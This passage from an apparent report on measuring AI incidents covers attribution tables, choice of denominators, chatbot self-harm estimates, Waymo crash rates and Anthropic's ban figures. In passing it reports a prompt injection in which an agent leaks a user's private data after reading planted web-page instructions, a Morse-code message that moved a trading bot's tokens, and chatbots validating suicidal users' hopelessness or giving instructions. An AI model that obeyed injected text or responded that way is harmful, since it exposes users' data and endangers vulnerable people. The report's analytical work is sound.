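| Model B | 5, 6 | 2 |

| Deployer | Incidents | Count |
|---|---|---|
| Pharmacy chain | 1, 2, 3 | 3 |
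| Letter-writing company | 4 | 1 |
| Homework company | 5 | 1 |
| Model B's lab | 6 | 1 |

| User | Incidents | Count |
|---|---|---|
| Forger | 3, 4, 5 | 3 |
| First customer | 1 | 1 |
| Second customer | 2 | 1 |
| No outside user | 6 | 1 |

Each table counts the same six events, so adding the three totals to get 18 would count each event three times. Incident 3 belongs in all three tables because it involved a model, a company's product and a person using it. In one of Atherton's entries, which has the same structure, a user of the social network X reportedly used a Morse code message to make a trading bot linked to the Grok model transfer $200,000 in digital tokens. Neither Incident 6 nor the Hugging Face break-in involved an outside user.

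It's easy to make this mistake with real data. The AI Incident Database includes Incident 1604 in both its list of agent developers and its list of agent deployers, so anyone who added the two lists together would count the break-in twice.

If model A gave bad medical advice in several products, the first table would help reveal it. The pharmacy chain can use the second to trace incidents to its own chatbot. Only the third shows that one man caused half of the incidents, because each of the three companies he used saw only one forgery.

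A party listed in a table was involved in an incident but was not necessarily at fault. The user table includes the two customers even though they were the ones harmed, so a table meant to find people who misuse AI should contain only incidents 3 to 5.

Several parties can also share the fault. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) gives the example of an agent that sends a user's private information to a stranger after reading malicious instructions on a web page. Whoever wrote the page planted the instructions, but the agent's makers may also have failed to filter what it reads. To separate such causes, investigators need the agent's activity logs, documentation of the system and details of the tools it used. Public databases rarely have this information, so tables based on them can list the parties involved but seldom show which were at fault.

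### How researchers attributed 9,001 incidents

To compare AI incidents with the risks that companies disclose to investors, Allmendinger and colleagues carried out one of the largest attribution exercises so far. They combined the AI Incident Database, the OECD monitor and the AIAAIC Repository, covering January 2016 to early September 2026.

To remove duplicates, they merged records that shared an article or a database number. They also screened out OECD events in which no harm had occurred. A program then grouped records with similar wording dated within 45 days of each other, and they used a language model to identify which ones described the same incident. They counted later lawsuits, fines and recalls as part of the original incident. They instructed the model to keep records separate when in doubt, because they preferred to risk counting an incident twice rather than losing one, so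 the final count may be somewhat too high.

For each incident, the researchers identified a *provider* and a *deployer*, following the EU's AI Act. A provider develops an AI system and offers it under its own name. A deployer uses the system under its own authority, unless the use is personal and non-professional. Someone who runs a deepfake scam for money is therefore a deployer, while a student who asks Google's Gemini for help with homework is not. This means the study's deployers can't all be read as companies with products, whereas in the pharmacy example anyone who operates the chatbot is a user.

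Allmendinger and colleagues also didn't rely on the databases' own labels. When hackers exploited Meta's support chatbot to take over Instagram accounts, the AI Incident Database listed both the hackers and Meta as deployers. The researchers listed only Meta, because it was running the system the hackers exploited.

A language model, Claude Opus 5.5, coded all 9,001 incidents and had to support every label with a quotation from the record or a linked article. A smaller model, Claude Sonnet 5.5, independently coded a 10% sample. The researchers measured agreement with *Cohen's kappa*, which is 0 when two coders agree as often as they would by chance and 1 when they always agree. If two coders agree on 90% of cases and would agree on 50% by chance, kappa is (0.90 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50) = 0.8.

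| Comparison | Kappa |
|---|---|
| Larger model and a human, all labels, 100 incidents | 0.92 |
| The two models, providers | 0.86–0.92 |
| The two models, deployers | 0.66–0.84 |

The ranges cover three runs. Agreement between models was lower for deployers than for providers, perhaps because news reports often don't make clear who was operating a system. A ranking of deployers from these data is therefore less certain than a ranking of providers.

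Agreement between the two models is also weaker evidence because both belong to the Claude family and may make the same mistakes. The comparison with a human is more convincing, but it covers about 1% of the incidents and combines all the labels, so it gives no separate figure for deployers. People don't always agree on such matters either. When Mengesha and colleagues asked four people whether database entries matched a question about chatbots, the average kappa between them was 0.68.

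Better coding can't recover names that are missing from the sources. Of the 3,828 incidents that involved malicious actors or misuse, 1,706 (45%) had no named provider or deployer. An analyst should keep the unnamed cases in a row marked "unknown". Dividing them among companies in proportion to the known cases would assume that the press identifies every company equally often.

When an incident had several deployers, Allmendinger and colleagues divided it equally among them to report results by company, so two deployers would each receive half an incident. This keeps the total correct, but one deployer may have been far more responsible than the other. They assigned incidents to providers only when they could not identify a deployer.

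### Supplied models, open weights and multiple accounts

That rule suits a study of company disclosures, but it would mislead in a comparison of labs. In the six-incident example, model A was involved in four incidents, yet the rule would assign none of them to its lab, because the pharmacy chain and the letter-writing company offered the products under their own names. The AI Act study calls a lab in this position an *upstream provider* and leaves it out of the main results.

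When the researchers tested the effect of including upstream providers, it added only 53 incidents to the 1,901 they could match to company filings, an increase of about 3%. But the test covered only companies that file reports with the US Securities and Exchange Commission. OpenAI and Anthropic weren't among them, so the 53 largely exclude incidents in which other firms' products ran on their models. Including upstream providers could therefore have a much larger effect on a comparison of labs.

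Anyone comparing labs therefore needs to record the product, the underlying model, and the model version in use on the day of the incident. A lab can change a model without telling the companies that use it. If the pharmacy chatbot starts giving bad advice after such a change, the chatbot will look worse in the deployer table even though the pharmacy chain changed nothing.

*Open-weight* models are harder to trace. Anyone can download the model files and run the model on their own computer, so the developer has no user accounts to close and no record of the conversations. Other people can also retrain the model. Suppose somebody removes a model's tendency to refuse harmful requests and publishes the altered version, which a fraudster then uses to write scam messages. The best record of the scam names both the original developer and the altered version, because naming only one would hide either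 the alteration or the model's origin. An analyst can then count altered versions separately or together with the original, but adding those two counts would count the same scam twice.

User tables have a similar problem, because one person or organised group can hold several accounts, and a whole office may share one. Atherton lists as one incident a covert campaign about US AI policy in which accounts linked to China reportedly used ChatGPT. A table by account would split that campaign into many rows instead of the single row it would have in a table by operation.

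A company can try to link accounts belonging to the same person through payment details, phone numbers or devices, but it may miss some repeat offenders or mistake two flatmates who share a payment card for one repeat offender. For research, it can publish counts both by account and by linked person, and explain how it made the links. It needs stronger evidence to close an account, because a wrong link could lock out an innocent customer.

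Even perfect linking within each company would not connect the forger's three forgeries, because he used three companies' products once each. The lab behind model A might link two of them, but only if the pharmacy chain and the letter-writing company passed on something that identified him. Linking all three would require the companies or their labs to share information about their users, which raises privacy problems.

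## Choosing the denominator

Suppose two chatbot services have these records for one year:

| | Service A | Service B |
|---|---|---|
| Incidents | 400 | 60 |
| Users | 100 million | 10 million |
| Conversations | 1,000 million | 300 million |
| Incidents per million users | 4 | 6 |
| Incidents per million conversations | 0.4 | 0.2 |

Service A has more incidents in total and twice as many per conversation, but B has 50% more per user. The ranking flips because B's users had 30 conversations each over the year, compared with 10 for A's users. The rate per user equals the rate per conversation multiplied by conversations per user, which is 0.4 × 10 = 4 for A and 0.2 × 30 = 6 for B.

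Both rates are correct, and each company could truthfully advertise the one that favors it. Someone with a single question to ask should prefer B, which has fewer incidents per conversation. An official comparing users' risk of harm over a year should worry more about B, although that risk is higher partly because B's users use it more. Counting messages instead of conversations could also reverse the ranking. If A's conversations average 20 messages and B's average 5, A has 20 incidents per billion messages and B has 40.

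### The candidates

| Denominator | Question | Who looks better | Who has the data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Users | How many incidents are there per user in a given period? | Services with many occasional users | The deployer, though it may count accounts instead of people |
| Conversations | How often does a conversation lead to harm? | Services whose users start many short conversations | The deployer |
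| Messages, or tokens (the word fragments a model processes) | How often does harm occur for a given amount of text? | Services with long conversations or wordy models | The deployer and often the lab |
| Agent tasks | How often does a job go wrong? | Products that split one job into many tasks | The deployer; the lab may see only separate requests |
| Deployments | How many incidents does a typical product have? | Labs whose model is in many little-used products | The lab, in part; nobody for open-weight models |
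| People affected | How likely is a person to come to harm, whether or not they use the system? | Systems that affect many people slightly | Often nobody |
| Miles | How often does a car crash over a given distance? | Operators that stick to easy roads | The operator |

A rate per user also depends on the length of the period. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates that about 0.15% of users active in a given week have conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. If the same people have these conversations every week, the yearly figure is also about 0.15%. If they are different people each week, it could reach 7.8% (52 × 0.15%). The weekly figure is consistent with both cases, which would call for different kinds of help.

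OpenAI also estimates that 0.05% of messages contain signs of suicidal thoughts or intent. That is a third of the figure for users, even though it includes both implicit and explicit signs. A user is counted in the weekly figure after one such conversation, no matter how many messages they send about other subjects that week.

Agent tasks have no natural size. If an agent books a flight, a hotel and a hire car, one company may log one task and another may log three. The second company's incident rate per task is then a third of the first's for the same work. An agent that works for a whole day also has more chances to do damage than one that renames a file, so hours of operation may be a better measure where companies record them.

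For some harms, the people at risk never use the system. *The Denominator Problem in AI Governance* (Santoro, 2026) gives hiring as an example. An estimated 99% of Fortune 500 companies use software to track job applicants, but calculating a rate of discrimination requires the number of hiring decisions that AI influences. Employers don't have to disclose that number, and software vendors don't report it. Choosing a denominator for deepfakes is even harder, because it could be the number of fake files, the number of people who see them or the number of situations in which one could do harm.

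Whichever unit an analyst picks, the incidents and the exposure have to cover the same products, places and dates. For example, ChatGPT's user total can't serve as the denominator for incidents in a pharmacy chain's app, even if the app runs on an OpenAI model, because that total doesn't include the app's users.

### Three denominators in a hospital

Santoro describes three possible denominators for health care, which has better records than most fields. The smallest unit is an output of the AI system, such as a risk score, whether or not a doctor sees it. The next is an *AI-assisted decision*, in which the system makes a recommendation and a clinician responds. The largest is a patient encounter in which an AI system is active in any way.

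Suppose a hospital's AI system produces a million outputs in a year across 5,000 patient stays. Doctors respond to 20,000 of its recommendations, and ten patients are harmed. The incident rate is 1 in 100,000 outputs, 1 in 2,000 assisted decisions or 1 in 500 stays. If the vendor then sets the system to recalculate its risk scores twice as often, the rate per output halves, even though the same number of patients are harmed.

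Santoro points out that each choice implies a different view of who is responsible. A rate per output directs attention to the model, a rate per decision to the doctor and the system together, and a rate per stay to the hospital. The choice also depends on what hospitals can record. A single stay can trigger hundreds of outputs, and current hospital software can't trace which one contributed to an injury. Hospitals could count assisted decisions if their electronic records consistently flagged them, but most records don't. Stays are the easiest to count, but a stay in which AI played a trivial part counts as much as one in which it drove the diagnosis.

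The rate per assisted decision seems the most useful of the three for improving care, because it covers the moments when the system can change what happens to a patient. To show that AI caused the injuries, researchers would still have to compare similar patients treated with and without it. Santoro also wants hospitals to break the denominator down by race, gender, insurance status and type of care, since a good overall rate can hide a bad one for a particular group.

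### Self-harm conversations in the United States

When nobody publishes the exposure, an analyst can sometimes build it from partial figures. For their question about US users who turn to chatbots with thoughts of suicide or self-harm, Mengesha and colleagues estimated the number of relevant conversations and of poor responses in these steps:

1. They took ChatGPT's weekly users, which rose from 140 million in January 2024 to about 850 million in December 2025, and filled in the missing months by assuming steady growth.
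2. They divided by ChatGPT's share of traffic to the main AI services, which fell from about 75% to about 60%, to estimate the users of all chatbots.
3. They multiplied by 18%, the proportion of ChatGPT's users who are in the United States. For January 2024 this gives 140 million ÷ 0.75 × 0.18, or about 34 million weekly users. By December 2025 the figure was 243 million.
4. They applied OpenAI's 0.15% to every week and every chatbot, which gives about 51,000 relevant conversations a week at the start and 365,000 at the end.
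5. They multiplied by the share of poor responses in OpenAI's tests of its default model. They put this at about 60% until July 2025, 20% in August and September, and 8% from October.

| | 2024 | 2025 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relevant conversations | 4 million | 12 million | 3 times |
| Poor responses | 2.4 million | 4 million | 1.7 times |
| Poor responses per relevant conversation | 60% | 33% | 0.56 times |

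The rate fell to about 0.56 of its earlier level while the number of poor responses rose by two thirds. (The paper prints the division the wrong way round, as 3/1.7 = 0.55. Three divided by 1.7 is about 1.8, and the correct calculation is 1.7 divided by 3.)

The yearly average doesn't show when the improvement happened. A monthly calculation with the same inputs puts roughly 80% of 2025's poor responses before August. By the end of the year, the assumed rate was 8%, a quarter of the average for 2025.

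The weakest input is the share of poor responses. OpenAI chose its test conversations because they were likely to make the models fail, and it warns that the error rates do not represent normal traffic. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* repeats the warning. A model that fails 60% of hard cases may fail a much smaller share of ordinary ones, so the estimates of 2.4 million and 4 million are probably too high. A response can also discourage self-harm and still fall short of OpenAI's standard.

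The trend is better supported, at least for the last step. Between the August and October versions of GPT-5, the failure rate on OpenAI's automated test fell from 23% to 9%, a drop of 61%. OpenAI estimated a similar drop of 65% in real traffic. The evidence is weaker for the comparison with the older GPT-4o. Clinicians who rated 630 answers found 52% fewer undesired ones from the new GPT-5, whereas going from 60% to 8% would be a drop of 87%. The clinicians agreed with one another only 71% to 77% of the time across the mental-health topics they rated.

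The 0.15% is uncertain too. These conversations are so rare that even an accurate detector will flag many harmless conversations, and OpenAI says that small changes in measurement can change the result a lot. The estimate also applies a figure published in October 2025 to every week since January 2024, when ChatGPT had a sixth as many users and perhaps a different mix of them.

### Do other chatbots resemble ChatGPT?

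The estimate assumes that users of every chatbot are in crisis equally often and that every chatbot responds as well as ChatGPT. These assumptions mattered more over time because other services' share of use grew to about 40%. Mengesha and colleagues acknowledge this and note that Google had released no comparable figure for Gemini by May 2026.

Later tests suggest that the second half of the assumption is wrong for some services. Liao, Lim and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing AI Companion Chatbot Safety for Vulnerable Users*, ran 960 simulated conversations with the public versions of six chatbots. Some were *companion apps*, which offer a character to befriend or confide in. A language model played six people, from a teenage boy to an elderly person, who were either thinking about suicide or planning it. Another model, GPT-5.4, labelled harmful behaviour in the replies, such as validating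 hopeless beliefs or giving instructions.

| Service | Conversations with at least five instances of harmful behaviour |
|---|---|
| Character.AI and Replika (companion apps) | 58–95% |
| Grok 4.3 | 65–100% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 28–43% |
| GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5 | 10–23% |

The exact percentages may be somewhat off, because real people in distress may write differently from a language model, the characters all lived in Singapore, and the labelling model came from the same company as one of the safest chatbots. But the gap between the top and bottom of the table is too large for these problems to explain easily. The products date from 2026, so we can't use the test to correct the estimate for 2024 and 2025, but it is hard to believe after seeing these results that chatbots performed equally well in those years.

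As a rough calculation, suppose ChatGPT improved from August 2025 as in the estimate, while the other services, which account for 40% of use, kept giving poor responses 60% of the time. The total for 2025 would then be about 5.4 million, and the rate per conversation would still have fallen, but only to 0.73 of its 2024 level instead of 0.56.

The first half of the assumption, that users on every platform are in crisis equally often, has had no comparable test. Character.AI, which had only 45 million monthly users in 2025, is popular with teenagers, and people often use companion apps for emotional support. The share of its conversations that involve a crisis could therefore be much higher than ChatGPT's.

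The unit of measurement also affects this comparison. In *What do AI chatbots do after users decline therapeutic redirection*, Nepal, Heo and colleagues (2026) sent 17 chatbots scripted messages about suicidal thoughts. In 99.7% of 2,550 conversations, the first reply recommended outside help, such as a crisis line. A rate per first reply would therefore show almost no difference between the chatbots.

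The simulated user then refused the help up to ten times. Gemini 3.7 Flash kept recommending it through an average of 9.94 refusals, and Claude Opus 5.5 through an average of 0.01. In all five pairs of older and newer versions tested, the newer chatbot stopped recommending help after fewer refusals, and in both OpenAI pairs the average fell by about half. Measured over a whole conversation, the chatbots differ widely, and newer versions aren't necessarily better.

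It isn't clear that giving up sooner is worse, though. The four Claude models rarely repeated the recommendation, but they asked about the user's safety in nearly every reply after a refusal. Gemini 3.7 Flash rarely asked about it once the user had changed the subject. Partnership on AI (2026), a group that develops guidance for AI companies, says the industry has not agreed on what counts as an appropriate response. Until it does, two analysts could read the same conversations and report different numbers of failures.

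### Four labels for a trend

Mengesha and colleagues turn such estimates into one of four labels, depending on how exposure and harm per use have changed.

| Label | Exposure | Harm per use |
|---|---|---|
| Escalating | Rising or steady | Rising |
| Mitigating | Rising | Falling or steady |
| Concentrating | Falling | Rising or steady |
| Receding | Falling or steady | Falling |

The self-harm estimate falls under "Mitigating". To allow for error, the researchers assumed that each harm figure could be off by a factor of two and each exposure figure by a factor of 1.5, then drew thousands of random combinations within roughly those limits. The result was "Mitigating" in 58.6% of draws and "Escalating" in 9.8%. In the other 31.6%, at least one trend was too small to classify. The error factors are rough guesses, so 58.6% is only a rough indication of confidence.

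"Mitigating" can sound like good news even when total incidents are growing, as they were here. "Concentrating" is even easier to misread. It applies when people use a system less and each use is at least as harmful as before, whether or not a few actors cause most of the incidents. Suppose use of the pharmacy chatbot halves from 10 million to 5 million conversations, and its incident rate rises from 2 to 3 per 100,000. The label is "Concentrating", although total incidents have fallen from 200 to 150 and may be spread evenly among customers. A lab whose four worst products cause half of its incidents could be labeled "Mitigating" if total use grows and the average rate falls.

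### Miles driven without a driver

Driverless cars need far less guesswork. US regulators require companies to report crashes, and a car records every mile it drives. Waymo, the robotaxi company that began as Google's self-driving project, had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by June 2026. It publishes its crash rates next to estimates for human drivers in the same areas:

| Crashes per million miles | Waymo | Human drivers | Difference |
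|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | −82% |
| Airbag deployment in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | −82% |
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | −95% |

Santoro's claim that cars are the one area of AI where the denominator problem largely doesn't exist is true mainly of Waymo, because companies have no national duty to report their miles. *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026) studied crashes from 2021 to 2024 that a reasonable person would have reported to the police. Waymo had 64 of these without a human driver, and its former rival Cruise had 41. Cruise's miles aren't public, so we can't tell which company crashed more often per mile. *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), a summary by IIHS, the road-safety institute where Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger work, says that no company except Waymo has made its miles public.

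With the miles settled, the main choice left is which human benchmark to use. Waymo's benchmark for human drivers is 1.95 injury crashes per million miles in Phoenix and 6.71 in San Francisco. Waymo's rate in San Francisco is 0.67, which is 90% below the local benchmark but only 66% below the Phoenix one.

Even for one city, the benchmark depends on the method. Teoh and colleagues estimate that human drivers in San Francisco have 1.27 injury crashes per million miles, less than a fifth of Waymo's estimate of 6.71 for human drivers. Waymo adjusts for the 32% of injury crashes that drivers don't report to the police, but that would only raise 1.27 to about 1.9. Most of the remaining gap is probably geographic, because Teoh and colleagues used the whole urban area, whereas Waymo gives more weight to the districts where its cars drive most, and crashes are generally more common in dense districts.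 Waymo's approach is better for comparing its cars with the human driving they replace, but it relies on more modelling. Waymo's cars do better than human drivers by either method, with 76% fewer injury crashes in the city according to the independent study.

Teoh and colleagues found that, across all four cities, Waymo had 1.28 reportable crashes per million miles, 68% fewer than the 4.06 for human drivers. Austin was the only city where Waymo's rate was higher, by 3%, but Waymo had driven very little there.

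The wrong unit can produce a false result even with perfect data. Police record a collision between two human drivers as one crash involving two vehicles, but when a Waymo car collides with a human-driven car, Waymo counts only its own vehicle. US figures for 2022 work out to 1.9 crashes, or 3.3 crashed vehicles, per million miles. Comparing Waymo's rate of crashed vehicles with the 1.9 instead of the 3.3 would make the company look about 1.7 times as dangerous as it is.

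Reporting miles per crash instead of crashes per mile also causes problems, because equal gains in miles per crash can be different reductions in the crash rate. A car that improves from 750,000 to 1 million miles between crashes has 25% fewer crashes per mile. A car that improves from 250,000 to 500,000 gains the same 250,000 miles but has 50% fewer crashes per mile.

Mileage also doesn't account for whether anyone is in the car. About half of the Waymo cars in the crashes that Teoh and colleagues counted were empty, with no occupants to injure. This lowers the number of injury crashes per mile even if the driving is no safer. Empty cars can't explain the whole difference, because airbag deployments don't depend on passengers and show a similar gap.

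The human average includes drunk, tired and distracted drivers, so it is the right benchmark for whether robotaxis make the roads safer than they are now. A careful driver can't use it to judge whether a robotaxi would do better than she would. Waymo's figures also combine every version of its software since the service began, and a new version could be better or worse than the average of those versions.

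### When only a proxy is available

Most AI products have no equivalent of the mile, so analysts use a *proxy*, a measurable quantity they hope rises and falls with exposure. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* contrasts a strong proxy, the autonomous miles that driverless car companies report to California, with a weak one, the stars that deepfake projects receive on GitHub. Programmers share code on GitHub and can star a project to bookmark it. The paper adds up the stars of eight major deepfake projects and halves the weight of each star every two years.

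The halving is sensible, since people abandon old software. But a star only records interest in a program, and someone who stars one may never run it or may use it to make a thousand fakes. The count also misses commercial deepfake services that keep their code private. If fraudsters move from public code to such services, the proxy will fall while exposure rises.

Mengesha and colleagues recommend giving no estimate when the plausible range for a figure spans more than a factor of 100. They could not classify the trend in deepfake scams. For voice-cloning fraud, they got a result only by using a broad population as the denominator instead of the people fraudsters had targeted, a substitution they consider weak.

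The most ambitious proxy covers the most capable AI systems as a whole. In *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026), a report on insuring AI agents, Trout, Koyejo and colleagues wanted an equivalent of road deaths per mile. They built one index of incidents and one of usage, both set to 1 in 2023. The incident index averages four series: relevant entries in the AI Incident Database, lawsuits, OpenAI's figures on harmful content, and Anthropic's figures on banned accounts and harmful content. The usage index averages user numbers for Gemini and ChatGPT, daily ChatGPT messages, tokens processed, and business spending on model access, which is given double weight.

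By 2025 the incident index had reached 3.77 and the usage index 19.26. Incidents had roughly doubled each year while usage grew by about 350% a year, so the ratio of incidents to usage fell by just over 80%. The ratio still fell in 44 of the 45 combinations that left out one or two of the series. The exception measured incidents using only the companies' own disclosures, which have little data for 2023.

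The evidence that the incident rate fell looks fairly solid, but the size of the fall depends heavily on which series an analyst uses. AI Incident Database entries per dollar of business spending fell to 8.7% of their 2023 level in two years, or by about 70% a year, as spending grew 25-fold. Only OpenAI's figures on harmful content allow a comparison in which incidents and usage come from the same company. Those incidents grew 5.1-fold from 2024 to 2025 while daily messages grew 5.8-fold, so the ratio fell by about 12%. This comparison matches numerator and denominator best, and it shows by far the smallest improvement.

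Trout and colleagues list several reasons for doubt. User totals don't reflect how much each person uses a service. Models that reason at length can use far more tokens for slightly better answers, and Google adds to the token count by running AI on every search. Spending depends on prices as well as use. They consider the incident index the weaker of the two, because it mixes real harm with blocked misuse and untested legal claims. A company that invests more in detection will also report more violations, even if its users behave no worse. Three yearly figures are too few to establish a trend statistically, and the ratio doesn't show how losses are distributed.

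## Allowing for unequal detection and reporting

Even with a perfect denominator, an incident rate can mislead if some companies find most of their incidents and others find few. Take two labs whose models handle the same number of conversations:

| | Lab A | Lab B |
|---|---|---|
| Incidents that happened | 1,000 | 2,000 |
| Reporting probability | 80% | 30% |
| Recorded incidents | 800 | 600 |

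Lab B's model caused twice as many incidents as lab A's, but A's published count is a third higher because A monitors more closely. If A switched off its monitoring, its published count would fall, but its users would be no safer.

Dividing each recorded count by its reporting probability gives the true totals: 800 ÷ 0.8 = 1,000 for A and 600 ÷ 0.3 = 2,000 for B. The reporting probability is hard to determine because there is no record of the incidents that went unnoticed.

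### Working with a range

An analyst who knows only a range for the reporting probability can still calculate a range for the number of incidents. Suppose A records between 60% and 90% of its incidents and B between 20% and 50%. A then had between 889 (800 ÷ 0.9) and 1,333 (800 ÷ 0.6) incidents, and B had between 1,200 (600 ÷ 0.5) and 3,000 (600 ÷ 0.2). The ranges overlap, so B could have had anywhere from 10% fewer incidents than A to 3.4 times as many. If an audit then showed that B records at most 40% of its incidents, B's minimum would rise to 1,500, which is more than A's maximum.

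Ranking the labs takes less information than estimating their totals, because only the ratio of their reporting probabilities matters. B had more incidents if A's reporting probability is more than 1.33 times B's (800 ÷ 600). If both labs ran the same monitoring software on similar conversations, the probabilities would probably be close, and A's higher count would mean that A really had more incidents.

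If the recorded incidents are genuine, their count is a minimum for the true number, but there may be no useful maximum. If B's reporting probability could be as low as 1%, its 600 recorded incidents could represent 60,000 actual incidents.

A lab can estimate its own reporting probability by planting known violations in its traffic and counting how many its monitors catch, though the result applies only to the kinds of violation it planted. It can also compare two separate lists of incidents, such as user complaints and monitor detections. If A's users complain about 100 incidents and A's monitors had already caught 80 of them, the monitors probably catch about 80% of all incidents. Ecologists estimate the number of fish in a lake the same way, by marking one catch and counting the marked fish in a second. The method assumes that the lists are independent. A spectacular failure is more likely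 to trigger a monitor and to draw a complaint, which makes the overlap too large and the estimated total too low.

### Testing news reports against California's records

*AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens*, by Sophia Abraham and colleagues, contains the best test of how far press coverage distorts the AI Incident Database. It compares the database's 75 driverless-car incidents, backed by 565 reports from July 2014 to February 2025, with the collision reports that California requires from every company testing such cars on its public roads. Companies must report a collision within ten days or face penalties.

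From January 2019 on, when the two records overlap, the database had at most four incidents in any month, while the state received up to 22 collision reports. The monthly counts were only weakly correlated, at 0.12, where 0 means no linear relationship and 1 a perfect one. Shifting the news-based counts by two months to allow for slow reporting raised the correlation only to 0.20, which wasn't statistically significant.

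The researchers then sorted each month into one of six phases, much as health agencies describe the stages of an epidemic. The phases are no known incidents, rare incidents, rapid expansion, two *endemic* phases in which incidents continue at a steady level (one without effective controls and one with them), and rare incidents under good control. The researchers assigned the phases by fixed rules based on the level and recent trend of the monthly incident count.

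The phases from the news data matched those from the state's data in 15.3% of months. Given how often each phase occurred in each series, chance alone would produce a match in 9.7% of months. Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance, is therefore (0.153 − 0.097) / (1 − 0.097) = 0.062, barely above the 0 expected by chance. The news data alone were therefore almost no help in working out which phase the state's data showed.

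Part of this disagreement was unavoidable. The database had no incidents at all in 54% of the months, while companies reported at least one collision to the state in every month, so those months could never match. In the remaining 39 months the two series agreed 13 times. (The paper gives the overlap as 85 months, but January 2019 to February 2025 is only 74.)

The two records also don't cover quite the same events. The database's 75 incidents include one involving the navigation app Waze's directions to drivers during a wildfire, and one about allegations that Tesla misrepresented its software. Neither could appear in a collision report from a company testing driverless cars. The low kappa therefore reflects different definitions as well as missed collisions, so it can't serve as an estimate of the reporting probability.

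News coverage can increase while collisions fall. In October 2023 the robotaxi company Cruise suspended operations after one of its cars dragged a pedestrian. Its collisions fell to nearly zero, but incidents in the database rose somewhat in the following months because the press covered the story so heavily.

### Correcting for delay and media attention

Abraham and colleagues tried to correct the news data for reporting delays before using it. The mean delay between a driverless-car incident and its report was 170 days, so the latest months always look safer than they were. The researchers fitted a curve to past delays and used it to estimate what share of each recent month's incidents had not yet been reported, a method health agencies call *nowcasting*. If 60% of incidents are normally reported within a month, three known incidents from last month become an estimate of five.

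Reporting delays are very uneven. The median delay from the fitted curve is about 17 days, so a few very late reports account for most of the mean. For deepfakes since 2021, the median was one day. Nowcasting can adjust for incidents that will be reported eventually, if future delays resemble past ones, but not for incidents that never reach the press.

The researchers corrected for media attention only in their deepfake data, because they judged that bursts of coverage after car crashes were too short to matter. They measured attention by how often people searched Google for "deepfake" each month. They then used a statistical model to predict the number of incidents from this measure and from GitHub stars, their proxy for exposure. They treated differences between the actual and predicted numbers as a sign of changing risk.

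With this correction, the risk from deepfakes rose sharply in March 2022 and stayed high for the next 43 months, whereas the raw count did not rise sharply until 2023. The result held when the researchers varied their settings, but there is no mandatory record of deepfakes to check it against, and the estimated effect of attention was not statistically significant. More seriously, people search for deepfakes partly because deepfakes cause harm. If harm and attention rise together, removing the effect of attention also removes some of the real increase.

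Because of these weaknesses, the researchers want experts to decide the phase, with the statistics as one input. To show what an expert could add, they read the reports on driverless cars, leaving out the Tesla incidents because a human was supposed to be supervising those cars. They picked out three turning points in California: Waymo's first incident in 2016, Cruise's expansion in 2022 and its exit in 2023. They write that this reading recovered two of the most important shifts in the state's record.

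Expert judgement seems sensible here, but the exercise is weak evidence for it. The researchers had already seen the state's data when they read the reports, and they didn't test a separate panel that hadn't. They also acknowledge that their turning points mark changes in how much the cars drove, not in how dangerous each mile was. A fair test would give the same reports to several experts who haven't seen the state's data and compare their answers.

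### Eleven million banned accounts

AI companies have far more data about misuse than journalists do, and some publish counts of the misuse they detect. The number of accounts Anthropic banned fell from 1.1 million in the second half of 2024 to 690,000 in the first half of 2025 (Anthropic, 2025). It then rose to 1.45 million in the second half of 2025 and 11.4 million, 7.9 times as many, in the first half of 2026 (Anthropic, 2026).

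| Period | Accounts banned | Appeals | Appeals per 1,000 bans |
|---|---|---|---|
| July–December 2024 | 1.1 million | 36,000 | 33 |
| January–June 2025 | 690,000 | 35,000 | 51 |
| July–December 2025 | 1.45 million | 52,000 | 36 |
| January–June 2026 | 11.4 million | 398,000 | 35 |

Anthropic's bans of Claude accounts rose 7.9-fold between the last two periods, but misuse of the chatbot may not have grown at the same rate. If 14.5 million accounts broke the rules in each period, and Anthropic caught 10% of them in the first and 79% in the second, it would have banned about as many accounts as it did. More customers, stricter enforcement or a wave of automated sign-ups could also have produced the rise. Anthropic doesn't explain the rise on its page or break the bans down by reason.

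The page's listed grounds for a ban include breaking the company's commercial terms and using Claude from a country where Anthropic doesn't offer it. A student in Shanghai banned for getting around the regional block to do her homework counts the same as someone banned for using Claude to write ransomware. In August 2025 the page mentioned only breaches of the Usage Policy, so the earlier and later figures may not cover the same things. This change can't explain the jump in 2026, because the page already listed the wider grounds in January.

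The closest explanation for the rise involves the regional rule. According to the Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Reportedly Moves Tightens Rules After Chinese Firms Bypass Claude Ban*, Anthropic said it was expanding its detection systems and closing accounts that broke its rules, after reports that Chinese firms were using Claude through foreign subsidiaries and other workarounds. This may have contributed to the rise, but by how much is unknown.

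Multiple accounts also inflate the count. 袁 (2026), in *Claude封号简史*, a history of Claude bans, recalls that Anthropic accused DeepSeek and other companies of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts for more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. Banning those accounts would add about 24,000 bans to the count for a handful of organisations. If someone opens a new account after each ban, better enforcement can also raise the count because the same person is banned more often.

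The appeals data give some idea of how many bans were mistakes. Anthropic reversed 42,000 bans in the first half of 2026, or 10.6% of appeals, up from 1,700, or 3.3%, in the previous half-year. People appealed about as often in both periods, at roughly 35 appeals per 1,000 bans. Either Anthropic was making more mistakes or it had become more willing to admit them.

The 42,000 reversals are 0.37% of all bans, but this doesn't show that the other 99.63% were justified, because most people never appealed. If unappealed bans were as likely to be mistaken as appealed ones, about 1.2 million would have been wrong. The true figure is probably lower, because people who know they broke the rules have less reason to appeal and nobody appeals for thousands of automated accounts. But it could exceed 1.2 million, because innocent customers may give up or lose an appeal.

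Anthropic also publishes detailed reports on individual cases, but these can't show what the 11.4 million accounts were doing. In *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), Anthropic describes them as the most notable and novel cases it found and warns that they aren't typical.

EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says Misuse Enforcement May Weigh on Revenue Growth* (2026) reports that customers who broke Anthropic's rules brought in an estimated 5% to 7% of its revenue from January to September 2026. The estimate, which comes from Anthropic's IPO filing, includes only the customers Anthropic caught, and the company expects it to change as detection improves.

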